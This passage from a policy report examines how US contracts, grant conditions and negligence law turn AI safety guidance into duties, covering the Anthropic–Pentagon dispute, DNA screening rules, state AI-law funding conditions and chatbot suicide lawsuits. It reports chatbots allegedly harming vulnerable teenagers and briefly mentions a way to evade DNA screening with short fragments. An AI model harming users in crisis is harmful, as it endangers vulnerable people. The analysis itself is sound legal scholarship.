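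The wider measures also affected Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures Lin reviewed took effect. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

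The two sides mostly agree that the department may decline a product whose terms it dislikes, but they disagree about whether a restriction the supplier has disclosed is a security threat. The fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation had little support, because nobody in the case before Lin disputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The department also tests each new version before approving it.

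Testing can't cover every request that might arise in a war, though. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said at the May hearing that the model was still "unpredictable". But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other opaque AI models, so unpredictability alone does not explain why it excluded only Anthropic.

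The government's other dealings with the company are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Besides the argument about unchecked power, the company says that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with a single conclusory sentence. It also argues that the majority gave an American company less procedural protection than foreign groups accused of terrorism receive, and that the majority overlooked the department's own words in finding no retaliation.

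The petition was still undecided on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Unless a court intervenes, the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force even though Lin set aside the other designation.

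### Terms for other developers

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI signed a contract with the department on the evening of 27 February, according to the newsletter *AI #158*. Hegseth's January directive called for the "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services, including OpenAI's and any the department signs with Google or xAI.

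In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". As a competitor who had just lost the work, he was not a neutral judge. But when a developer permits any lawful use, a safeguard that only repeats existing law adds little. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

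### Safety rules that depend on the buyer

A government can use its purchasing power to remove a safety rule as easily as to impose one. The clauses on unbiased AI add duties for developers, while Hegseth's directive removes restrictions, as GSA's March draft would have done for civilian agencies. A developer's rule stays in a contract only while the customer accepts it, and a customer with several capable suppliers has little reason to accept a rule it dislikes. Anthropic could keep its two bans partly because it had many other customers, unlike a smaller company that depended on military sales.

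A model trained to refuse certain uses may still refuse them after the contract term restricting those uses is gone. But the D.C. Circuit counted trained refusals as part of the risk, so developers that want military work now have a reason to train fewer refusals into their military models.

A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the limits to public law. If Congress prohibited the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, the same wording would exclude them for every supplier, and no company would need to negotiate over them.

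## How do grant conditions turn guidance into a duty?

An agency can turn guidance into a duty by making compliance with it a condition of a grant. Biologists have worked under such conditions since 1976. Federal agencies have seldom used them for AI, and the most prominent AI condition so far is about which laws states may enforce.

### What a recipient agrees to

Under a 1977 statute, an agency signs a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own use, and makes a grant when it mainly wants to support someone else's work for a public purpose. If the agency expects to take a substantial part in that work, the award is called a cooperative agreement. The categories overlap for research, and *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) points out that an agency can evade some oversight by choosing the wrong one.

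Grant recipients choose and buy their own software. A state that buys a model for its benefits office with federal grant money signs its own contract with the vendor, and that contract would not normally include GSA's clause. OMB's memoranda on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10 and M-25-21, don't apply to grants either. A federal agency would therefore have to test and monitor the disability benefits model described earlier, but a state could buy the same model with a federal grant and not have to follow any of the seven practices unless the grant required them.

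The agency can add such requirements at two stages. It first publishes a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO), which describes the programme, who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications and what recipients may not do. Applicants who promise to follow outside guidance score better if the agency cites it in the review criteria, and recipients have to follow it if the agency cites it as a restriction. The award document then sets out the terms, often including general ones that the agency puts in all its awards. A term can make an outside document binding by naming it. The recipient accepts the terms by signing or by drawing the money, and has to pass the relevant ones on to subrecipients, such as a partner university.

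Agencies can rarely add rules to a grant once funding has begun, so they have to anticipate problems. Bateyko and Levy give the example of a Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) grant for reducing crime. Some public housing officials bought cameras with the money and used them to watch their tenants, in some cases with facial recognition, and to justify evictions. When members of Congress asked HUD to intervene, it replied that the officials had broken no rules. HUD could only ban automated surveillance in future grants, which it did.

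If a recipient breaks a term, OMB's general rules for grants let the agency withhold payments, suspend or terminate the award, or refuse further awards. The agency can also disallow a cost, so a university that spent $20,000 of its grant on a forbidden purchase would have to cover that amount itself. Agencies seldom reclaim money, but most recipients want another grant, and the False Claims Act applies to false certifications by grantees as well as contractors.

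### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They concluded that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments, but that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

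The Asilomar statement was not binding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned much of it into detailed guidelines in July 1976 and sent them to more than 25,000 grantees. NIH could refuse to fund research that ignored the guidelines, although it did not regulate laboratories. Scientists had to file a signed agreement to follow the guidelines.

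By 1980 the NIH guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support, including experiments NIH did not pay for. Most experiments needed advance approval from the institution's own biosafety committee. A professor at such an institution therefore couldn't avoid the rules by using private money.

In an early penalty, NIH barred Charles Thomas, a biochemist at Harvard Medical School, from spending his grant on recombinant DNA research because he had not filed his agreement by the deadline of 15 November 1977. According to The Harvard Crimson (1977), NIH noticed the missing agreement only after the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, asked it to investigate whether Thomas had violated the guidelines.

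The best-known case is that of Martin Cline, a professor of medicine at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Cline wanted to treat severe inherited blood diseases by putting new genes into patients' cells. UCLA's committee on human subjects considered his proposal for a year without deciding, and in July 1980 he went ahead with patients in Israel and Italy. An Israeli committee had approved a version of the experiment without recombinant genes. Cline used them anyway, because he thought they would make the treatment more likely to work at no extra risk, and told the Israeli doctors afterwards by telephone. UCLA's committee meanwhile rejected the proposal because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

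After an investigation, NIH withheld the $162,283 remaining in one of Cline's grants. It required advance NIH approval for his future work with patients or recombinant DNA, and it sent its findings to the people who would review his next applications. Two other NIH institutes put conditions on the grants he held from them. Cline appealed, and the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalties as reasonable in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982).

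The grant that Cline lost was for research on mice, and his application had proposed neither human experiments nor recombinant DNA. He had paid for the experiments abroad partly with UCLA's nonfederal funds. NIH could therefore punish a breach in one project by taking money from another, which gives a grant condition much more power over a scientist with several grants. The case doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because Cline had also broken a binding federal regulation on human subjects, and the Departmental Appeals Board relied on both the guidelines and the regulation.

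Companies without NIH money had no duty to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered them, but passed none. NIH instead invited companies to register their projects voluntarily and to ask its advisory committee before growing modified organisms in large volumes. Participants included Genentech and Eli Lilly, which were developing insulin made by bacteria.

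The companies had reasons to cooperate. Open defiance might have revived the bills, the companies needed federal approval to sell their drugs, and a few cities, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the guidelines binding on everyone. But NIH could not inspect or penalise a company it did not fund, and much of what outsiders knew about safety in industrial laboratories came from the companies themselves.

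### DNA screening, from advice to a purchasing rule

The NIH guidelines governed what grantees did in their own laboratories. Rules on synthetic DNA also affect the companies that sell to grantees. Laboratories can order DNA sequences online, so someone could in principle order the parts of a dangerous virus. Suppliers can reduce this risk by comparing each order with known pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is.

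*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. In the mid-2000s, companies developed screening software for voluntary use. The US government published its first guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice and revised it in 2023.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then tied screening to research money. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in April 2024, directed agencies to require recipients of federal research funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework's practices. The same executive order also led to M-24-10, but that memo exempted grants, so its risk controls did not apply to grantees' AI.

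The framework relied on attestations, signed statements by suppliers that they complied. The chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, signed one in September 2024. The company committed to telling its federally funded customers and their funding agencies within 72 hours if it stopped complying (Twist Bioscience, 2024). It had no grant to lose, but those customers could not have kept buying from it without the statement.

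The rule then nearly disappeared. In *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told researchers to expect a requirement to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The agencies missed his deadline by 15 months, and in June 2026 Epstein and colleagues still described the future of screening as uncertain.

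The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe a stricter system, in which the government checks much of what suppliers used to certify for themselves:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
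|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers sign an attestation | NIST verifies those who do the screening; the health department lists approved suppliers |
| Shortest orders to screen | 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
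| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report them directly to federal authorities |

A recipient that breaks the 2026 rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act.

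The requirements take effect in stages and will not apply in full until October 2027. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but noted that an attacker could get around it by ordering many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and joining them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for all the work it has to do in a short time.

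Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. A supplier that serves both markets may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce biological and nuclear threats, wants Congress to close this gap by merging two pending bills. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about economic pressure, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access requirements may lead suppliers abroad to adopt screening too.

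### What funding notices say about AI

Bateyko and Levy wanted to know whether agencies had put similar conditions on AI in individual grant programmes. They collected 40,514 notices posted on Grants.gov, the government's grants website, between 2009 and 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched for 13 terms from OMB's memoranda, such as "machine learning" and "generative AI", and found 633 notices that used at least one. They read these and discarded irrelevant matches, which left 407.

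They then sorted each notice by how it dealt with AI:

| What the notice did | Notices |
|---|---|
| Funded research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggested AI as a tool for reaching the programme's goals | 109 |
| Funded AI education or training | 108 |
| Funded the creation or use of an AI tool | 60 |
| Encouraged work with AI businesses | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 notices, or about 2%, set explicit conditions or review criteria for AI. More might have been expected to, because Bateyko and Levy counted 25 notices in areas that OMB treats as potentially high-impact, such as predicting which people on parole will reoffend.

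Not all of the nine were about public risk. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using ChatGPT and similar tools to write teaching materials, partly because of intellectual property concerns. Under a water pollution programme, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. A 2018 notice from the National Institute of Justice was closer to a safety rule because it required grantees to submit their prototype tools against human trafficking for a third-party audit.

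The count probably misses some conditions. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of their notices to Grants.gov, and the two largest funders of basic research, NIH and the National Science Foundation, were absent from the data. The researchers also counted general terms, such as those on data protection, only if the agency had said they applied to AI. But the count would have to be missing a great many conditions to change the conclusion that agencies promoted AI far more often than they restricted it.

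Some newer terms cover how people apply for grants. NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not accept applications substantially developed by AI, and that it might disallow costs or terminate an award if it found such use after making the award. This policy binds scientists and their universities, but not the company whose model wrote the application.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that uses federal money to discourage states from regulating AI. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), for which Congress provided about $42 billion in 2021 to extend internet access. States planned to spend much less than that on building networks, and the order applies to the remainder, known as non-deployment funds. The order, as quoted by the legal website Lawfare, requires the Commerce Department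 to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Other grant programmes could have similar conditions. The order also tells agencies to consider whether they can make discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing conflicting AI laws, or not enforcing existing ones while it receives the money, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*.

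This condition applies to states and gives developers no new duties. If it works, developers will have fewer duties, because a state that wants the grant money may repeal its AI laws or stop enforcing them.

About $20 billion in broadband funds was still on hold at the end of June 2026, when the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, promised guidance that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September NTIA put some of the money towards a new round of bidding and left other uses for a later update (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). It is not clear that any state has yet lost broadband money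 over an AI law.

In November, California accepted its BEAD funding but disputed conditions affecting its rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve everyone (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). About $1.4 billion was at stake, and California's objections did not persuade NTIA. A state with an AI law could also accept the funding and contest the condition, but it would risk having to repay the money.

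### Constitutional limits on conditions

The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to money for states, within limits. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a "bill of rights" in a federal funding statute. The Court compared such statutes to contracts and held that Congress must state conditions unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting. It found that the bill of rights expressed only a preference and bound nobody. Vague AI principles in a funding statute could be unenforceable for the same reason.

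In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. A grant condition must be clear, serve the general welfare, relate to the federal interest in the programme and not require anything unconstitutional. The drinking age was related to highway safety, and the possible loss was small enough to leave states a real choice.

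In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), by contrast, states that refused to expand Medicaid could have lost all their existing Medicaid money, over 10% of an average state's budget. Seven justices found this threat coercive.

The BEAD condition is probably not coercive by that standard, because $1.4 billion is less than 1% of what California spends in a year. Its connection to the broadband programme is more doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* quoted one observer who thought the most interesting legal question would be how the Commerce Department linked the two. The order requires the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and AI applications that need fast networks. That may be hard for a law on hiring algorithms, for example, which has no obvious effect on whether a rural home gets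 a fibre connection.

States may have a better argument that the Commerce Department lacks the authority to set these conditions. Only Congress can set conditions or allow an agency to set them, and the 2021 statute does not mention AI laws. The order relies on provisions about approving states' plans and the use of funds, which the department would have to interpret very broadly.

Courts have rejected some of the administration's other new grant terms. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island, William Smith, ruled that the government could not require states to help with immigration enforcement to receive emergency management grants. He found the terms vague, coercive and unrelated to the purpose of many of the grants. Another judge on that court had blocked a similar condition on transport funds in June.

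Universities and companies can't use the arguments that protect states from coercion, but they can argue that Congress didn't authorize a condition or that it violates their free speech rights. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health charities to adopt the government's view of prostitution as a condition of AIDS funding. An agency could therefore more easily defend a rule about how a funded model answers questions than a rule about what its developer says elsewhere.

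A grant recipient who persuades one court that an agency's guidance is unlawful may still have to sue in another for the money. In August 2025 the Supreme Court considered NIH's termination of hundreds of research grants under new policy guidance. In an emergency order, the Court ruled by five votes to four that challenges to the terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. A different five-justice majority let the challenge to the guidance itself continue in federal district court.

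### When does a condition reach the supplier?

Grant conditions directly bind a developer that takes a grant, as they did the builders of the tools against human trafficking. A developer that only sells to grantees has to comply when the condition limits what grantees may buy, grantees can tell which products qualify, and the sales are worth more to the developer than the cost of compliance. DNA screening meets the first two requirements through its list of approved suppliers, and it also meets the third for a company like Twist that sells to many research laboratories.

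The AI conditions that Bateyko and Levy found mostly fail to give developers guidance on building better models. They instead require grantees to disclose their use of AI or avoid it, which may lose a developer some customers.

Suppose a research agency allowed grantees to use only language models whose developers had hired an external safety auditor. A university would ask the developer for a signed statement that it had done so. If funded researchers bring the developer $30 million a year and the audit costs $2 million, the developer will probably get the audit and sign. If the agency instead demanded changes to the model that cost $100 million, the developer would do better to give up those customers.

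The six companies in the White House Accord have already promised to hire such auditors, so the statement would require little more of them. It would also give their promise some legal force, because a developer that knowingly lied to help a university obtain federal money could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

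## When does ignoring guidance count as negligence?

Under American law, ignoring guidance is evidence that a company failed to take reasonable care, and a jury weighs it with the other evidence. It is rarely negligence in itself. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held an AI developer liable for an injury because it departed from the NIST AI RMF or a similar document.

Negligence law applies to companies that contracts and grants don't cover, because it doesn't require their agreement. Someone injured by a chatbot can sue the developer even if the developer has never sold to the government or promised to follow a framework. The court may then judge the developer's conduct partly by guidance the developer never accepted.

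### Where guidance fits in a negligence case

Negligence is mostly state law, and the details vary, but a plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The defendant had a legal obligation to take care. A company whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury usually has one, but courts are more reluctant to make a company protect people from someone else's crime.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances. Lawyers call that level of care the standard of care.
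3. **Causation.** The injury would probably not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of injury that made the conduct careless.
4. **Harm.** The plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Guidance matters mainly to breach. It can also help show that a danger was foreseeable, since a developer can't easily claim otherwise if a federal agency had already described the danger publicly. It is much less useful for proving causation.

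### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its ropes. It hit a tanker, leaked and sank. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak.

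Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

He put no numbers into the formula. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to expect the barge's owner to have an attendant on board during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

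Suppose a company is about to release a tutoring chatbot for teenagers. Testing how it responds to users in a mental health crisis would cost $600,000, including the cost of the delay. Without the tests, there is a 2% chance of a defect that would cause $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, more than the cost of testing, so skipping the tests looks negligent.

That calculation assumes the tests would remove the whole risk. If they caught half of such defects, they would prevent $1 million of expected harm and still be worth the cost. If they caught only one in five, they would prevent $400,000, and a company that skipped them could argue that it had acted reasonably. Economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, rather than with the whole risk. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue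 that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the modern economic one.

Adding up everyone's costs and losses is also controversial. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the California Law Review, proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. If the tutoring company passed the cost of testing on to a million subscribers, each would pay 60 cents. If the whole $2 million risk fell on 1,000 vulnerable teenagers, tests that caught one defect in five would spare each of them $400 of expected harm. Under this approach, the company should probably run the tests, even though their total cost exceeds the total expected harm they would prevent.

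The NIST AI RMF recommends testing but gives no figures for how likely a defect is or how often tests would catch it. A plaintiff could use the framework to show that testing was a well-known precaution, but would need an expert to estimate both figures for the defect in question.

### Custom and voluntary standards

Companies often defend themselves by pointing out that their competitors did the same. Hand dealt with this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Radio weather reports would have warned the captains to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with receivers.

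Hand still found the tugs at fault. He accepted that reasonable care usually means doing what most people in a business do, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could protect a slow tow from a danger the crew could not otherwise learn about. He concluded that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

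Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from one is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. The Restatement is a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and is itself a kind of soft law that gains force when courts adopt it. Courts generally treat voluntary safety standards much as they treat custom.

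Safety statutes can have a stronger effect. In many states, a defendant who violates one without an excuse is automatically negligent, a rule called negligence per se. The statute must be designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect a group that includes the plaintiff. The rule exists because the legislature has already decided what reasonable care requires, so a jury doesn't need to. No legislature has made that decision about the NIST AI RMF, which remains voluntary.

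| What the defendant departed from | Usual effect on proof of breach | If the defendant complied |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statute | Negligence in itself in many states; a presumption or evidence in others | Evidence of care, but a court can require more |
| Industry custom | Evidence of negligence | Evidence of care |
| Voluntary standard or framework | Evidence of negligence, if the judge admits it | Evidence of care |
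| The company's own policy | Often evidence, though many judges hesitate to penalise ambitious policies | Weak evidence, because the company chose the policy |

A legislature can make negligence easier to prove by turning a recommended precaution into a legal requirement. Since January 2026, a California statute has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An operator without one is now breaking the law, and in California, violating a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence that the company can try to rebut.

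### NIST documents in data-breach suits

Data-breach lawsuits offer a preview of how courts may use the AI framework. NIST published its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and people whose data was stolen now routinely allege that the company that was hacked failed to follow it. Some complaints cite individual items by code, such as PR.AC-1, which concerns managing users' identities and passwords.

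Judges usually encounter these allegations when the company asks them to dismiss the case, a stage at which they must assume the plaintiff's facts are true. A list of NIST items the company missed makes carelessness more plausible and can help the case survive. Most surviving cases settle, so juries have had very few chances to decide how much a departure from the framework should count. No prominent ruling appears to treat such a departure as negligence in itself.

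The Equifax litigation shows why plaintiffs look for a statute as well. In 2017 hackers exploited a software flaw to take personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The Department of Homeland Security had warned about the flaw two months before the theft began, and Equifax's own policy called for fixing it within 48 hours. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia let ordinary negligence claims proceed. He also allowed a claim of negligence per se, but that claim was based on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices. Other judges have refused to allow negligence per se claims based on that Act.

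Two disputes between banks and their customers came closer to testing a guidance document. They were not negligence cases, because they concerned a statute under which a bank can avoid responsibility for a fraudulent transfer if its security was "commercially reasonable". In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves sent $440,000 of a company's money to Cyprus. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on guidance from the federal banking regulators when it found the bank's security reasonable. The customer had also turned down an option that required two employees to approve each transfer.

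In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit had before it the same guidance that helped the court decide *Choice Escrow*, but it found the bank's security unreasonable. The bank had the recommended kind of software, which flagged the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody was monitoring the warnings.

### What plaintiffs cite against AI developers

The main AI injury suits concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. He had used the company's Character.AI app heavily. Her claims included negligence, negligence per se and strict product liability, according to Tech Policy Press. Strict liability for a defective product does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless.

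In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm or provide adequate safety precautions, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She relied on allegations that the defendants knew of the danger. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

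Conway was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on a technology law blog, had warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes two negligence claims, one about the design of ChatGPT and the other about a failure to warn. To show that OpenAI was careless, they point to changes in the company's own guidelines for its models:

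- **July 2022:** the guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, as TIME reports.
- **May 2024:** they told it not to change or quit the conversation, and also not to encourage self-harm.
- **February 2025:** OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from a list of disallowed content in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This was two months before Adam died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

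These documents help the Raines more than a general framework would, because the old rule shows that OpenAI had recognised the danger and that a stricter response was feasible. But it doesn't prove that the stricter response was safer, since a person in crisis might be worse off if the chatbot ended the conversation. The jury would have to decide whether the change was careless or a defensible judgment about how to help.

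OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated the Raines' suit with 11 others (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The group had grown to 33 by December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If OpenAI wins that argument, the families will have to rely more on negligence, so evidence about what a careful developer would have done will become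 more important.

Several plaintiffs have also claimed negligence per se. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the suits make such claims, out of eight described in a motion. All four rely on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one adds manslaughter. The plaintiffs chose criminal statutes because violating voluntary AI guidance can't support this kind of claim. They will still have to show that laws written for people who act deliberately apply to a chatbot's answers.

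Courts have decided little else. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal wrongful-death suit, while the state cases went ahead. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that the risk of users harming others may differ from the risk of self-harm (Daily Journal). A document about suicide prevention may therefore do little to help a shooting victim's claim. OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

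Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. One of their examples is an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states can pursue an accusation of deceiving the public without showing that the broken pledge caused a particular injury. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

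### Do professionals respond to a change in the standard?

The best evidence that the content of a liability standard can change behaviour comes from medicine. American states traditionally judged doctors by the practices of other local doctors, but over several decades many switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these switches as a natural experiment. Because states switched at different times, he compared changes in treatment where the law changed with trends elsewhere.

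After a state adopted a national standard, its rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures moved 30 to 50% closer to the national rates. For example, if doctors in a state performed an operation on 30 of every 1,000 patients and the national figure was 20, the state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27. In a state that started at 10, it would rise to between 13 and 15.

*Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes, 2015) found a similar pattern in county data. Local surgery rates moved towards national rates after the law changed, especially in rural counties. The first result is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of one dataset, although both studies rely on the same changes in the law.

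The reason practice changed is less clear. Frakes's appendix explains that the old rule also required plaintiffs to use local doctors as witnesses, and some of those doctors may have been unwilling to testify against colleagues. Abandoning the rule could therefore have made it easier to sue, as well as changing what counted as good care. A change in the mix of doctors may also explain some of the effect. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* reports that regions with relatively few surgical specialists gained them after the switch, without losses in regions that had relatively many. Moving closer to the national average also does not necessarily mean that doctors treated patients better.

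Medical malpractice is a limited comparison for AI. It is an exception to *The T.J. Hooper*, because courts mostly let the profession's customs define reasonable care. Doctors also had an established national practice to copy, which AI developers mostly lack. Frakes and Jena suggest that malpractice law often has little independent effect because it mostly holds doctors to what they already do, and that changing the standard can have a larger effect. For AI, this suggests that guidance describing current industry practice will change little, even if courts adopt it. Guidance that sets a higher standard could change a lot, but only if developers can tell what it requires.

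### Will AI frameworks become the standard of care?

There is a reasonable case that courts will rely on such guidance, at least in part, to decide whether a developer was negligent. Judges and juries need a standard to measure a developer's conduct against, and a public document from a neutral agency is easier to defend than the opinion of an expert hired by one side. If the Energy Department's purchasing clause leads many vendors to test their models with matched prompts, such testing may also become an industry custom that even a plaintiff with no connection to the government could cite.

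But the NIST AI RMF is vague about what a developer has to achieve. It sets no acceptable level of risk, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the same company had followed it. A narrower document, such as a protocol for testing how a model responds to suicidal teenagers, would be much more useful in court. The data-breach cases support this, since failing to fix a known flaw within 48 hours is easier to prove than poor risk management.

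Critics also worry that firms would write their own standard. The six companies in the White House Accord are setting their own minimum internal standards. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find that a whole industry did too little, which partly answers this worry. It helped in that case that one company had already equipped its tugs with radios. If one AI developer adopts a stricter test and shows that it is affordable, its competitors will find it harder to call the test unreasonable. But if they all keep to the same low standard, a plaintiff has to persuade a jury that a precaution nobody has tried would have worked.

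Liability could even make companies' policies less informative. The Raines could trace OpenAI's changes because the company had written its rules down. A cautious lawyer might advise another developer to write fewer or vaguer rules. But a company without written safety rules will struggle to show a jury that it took care.

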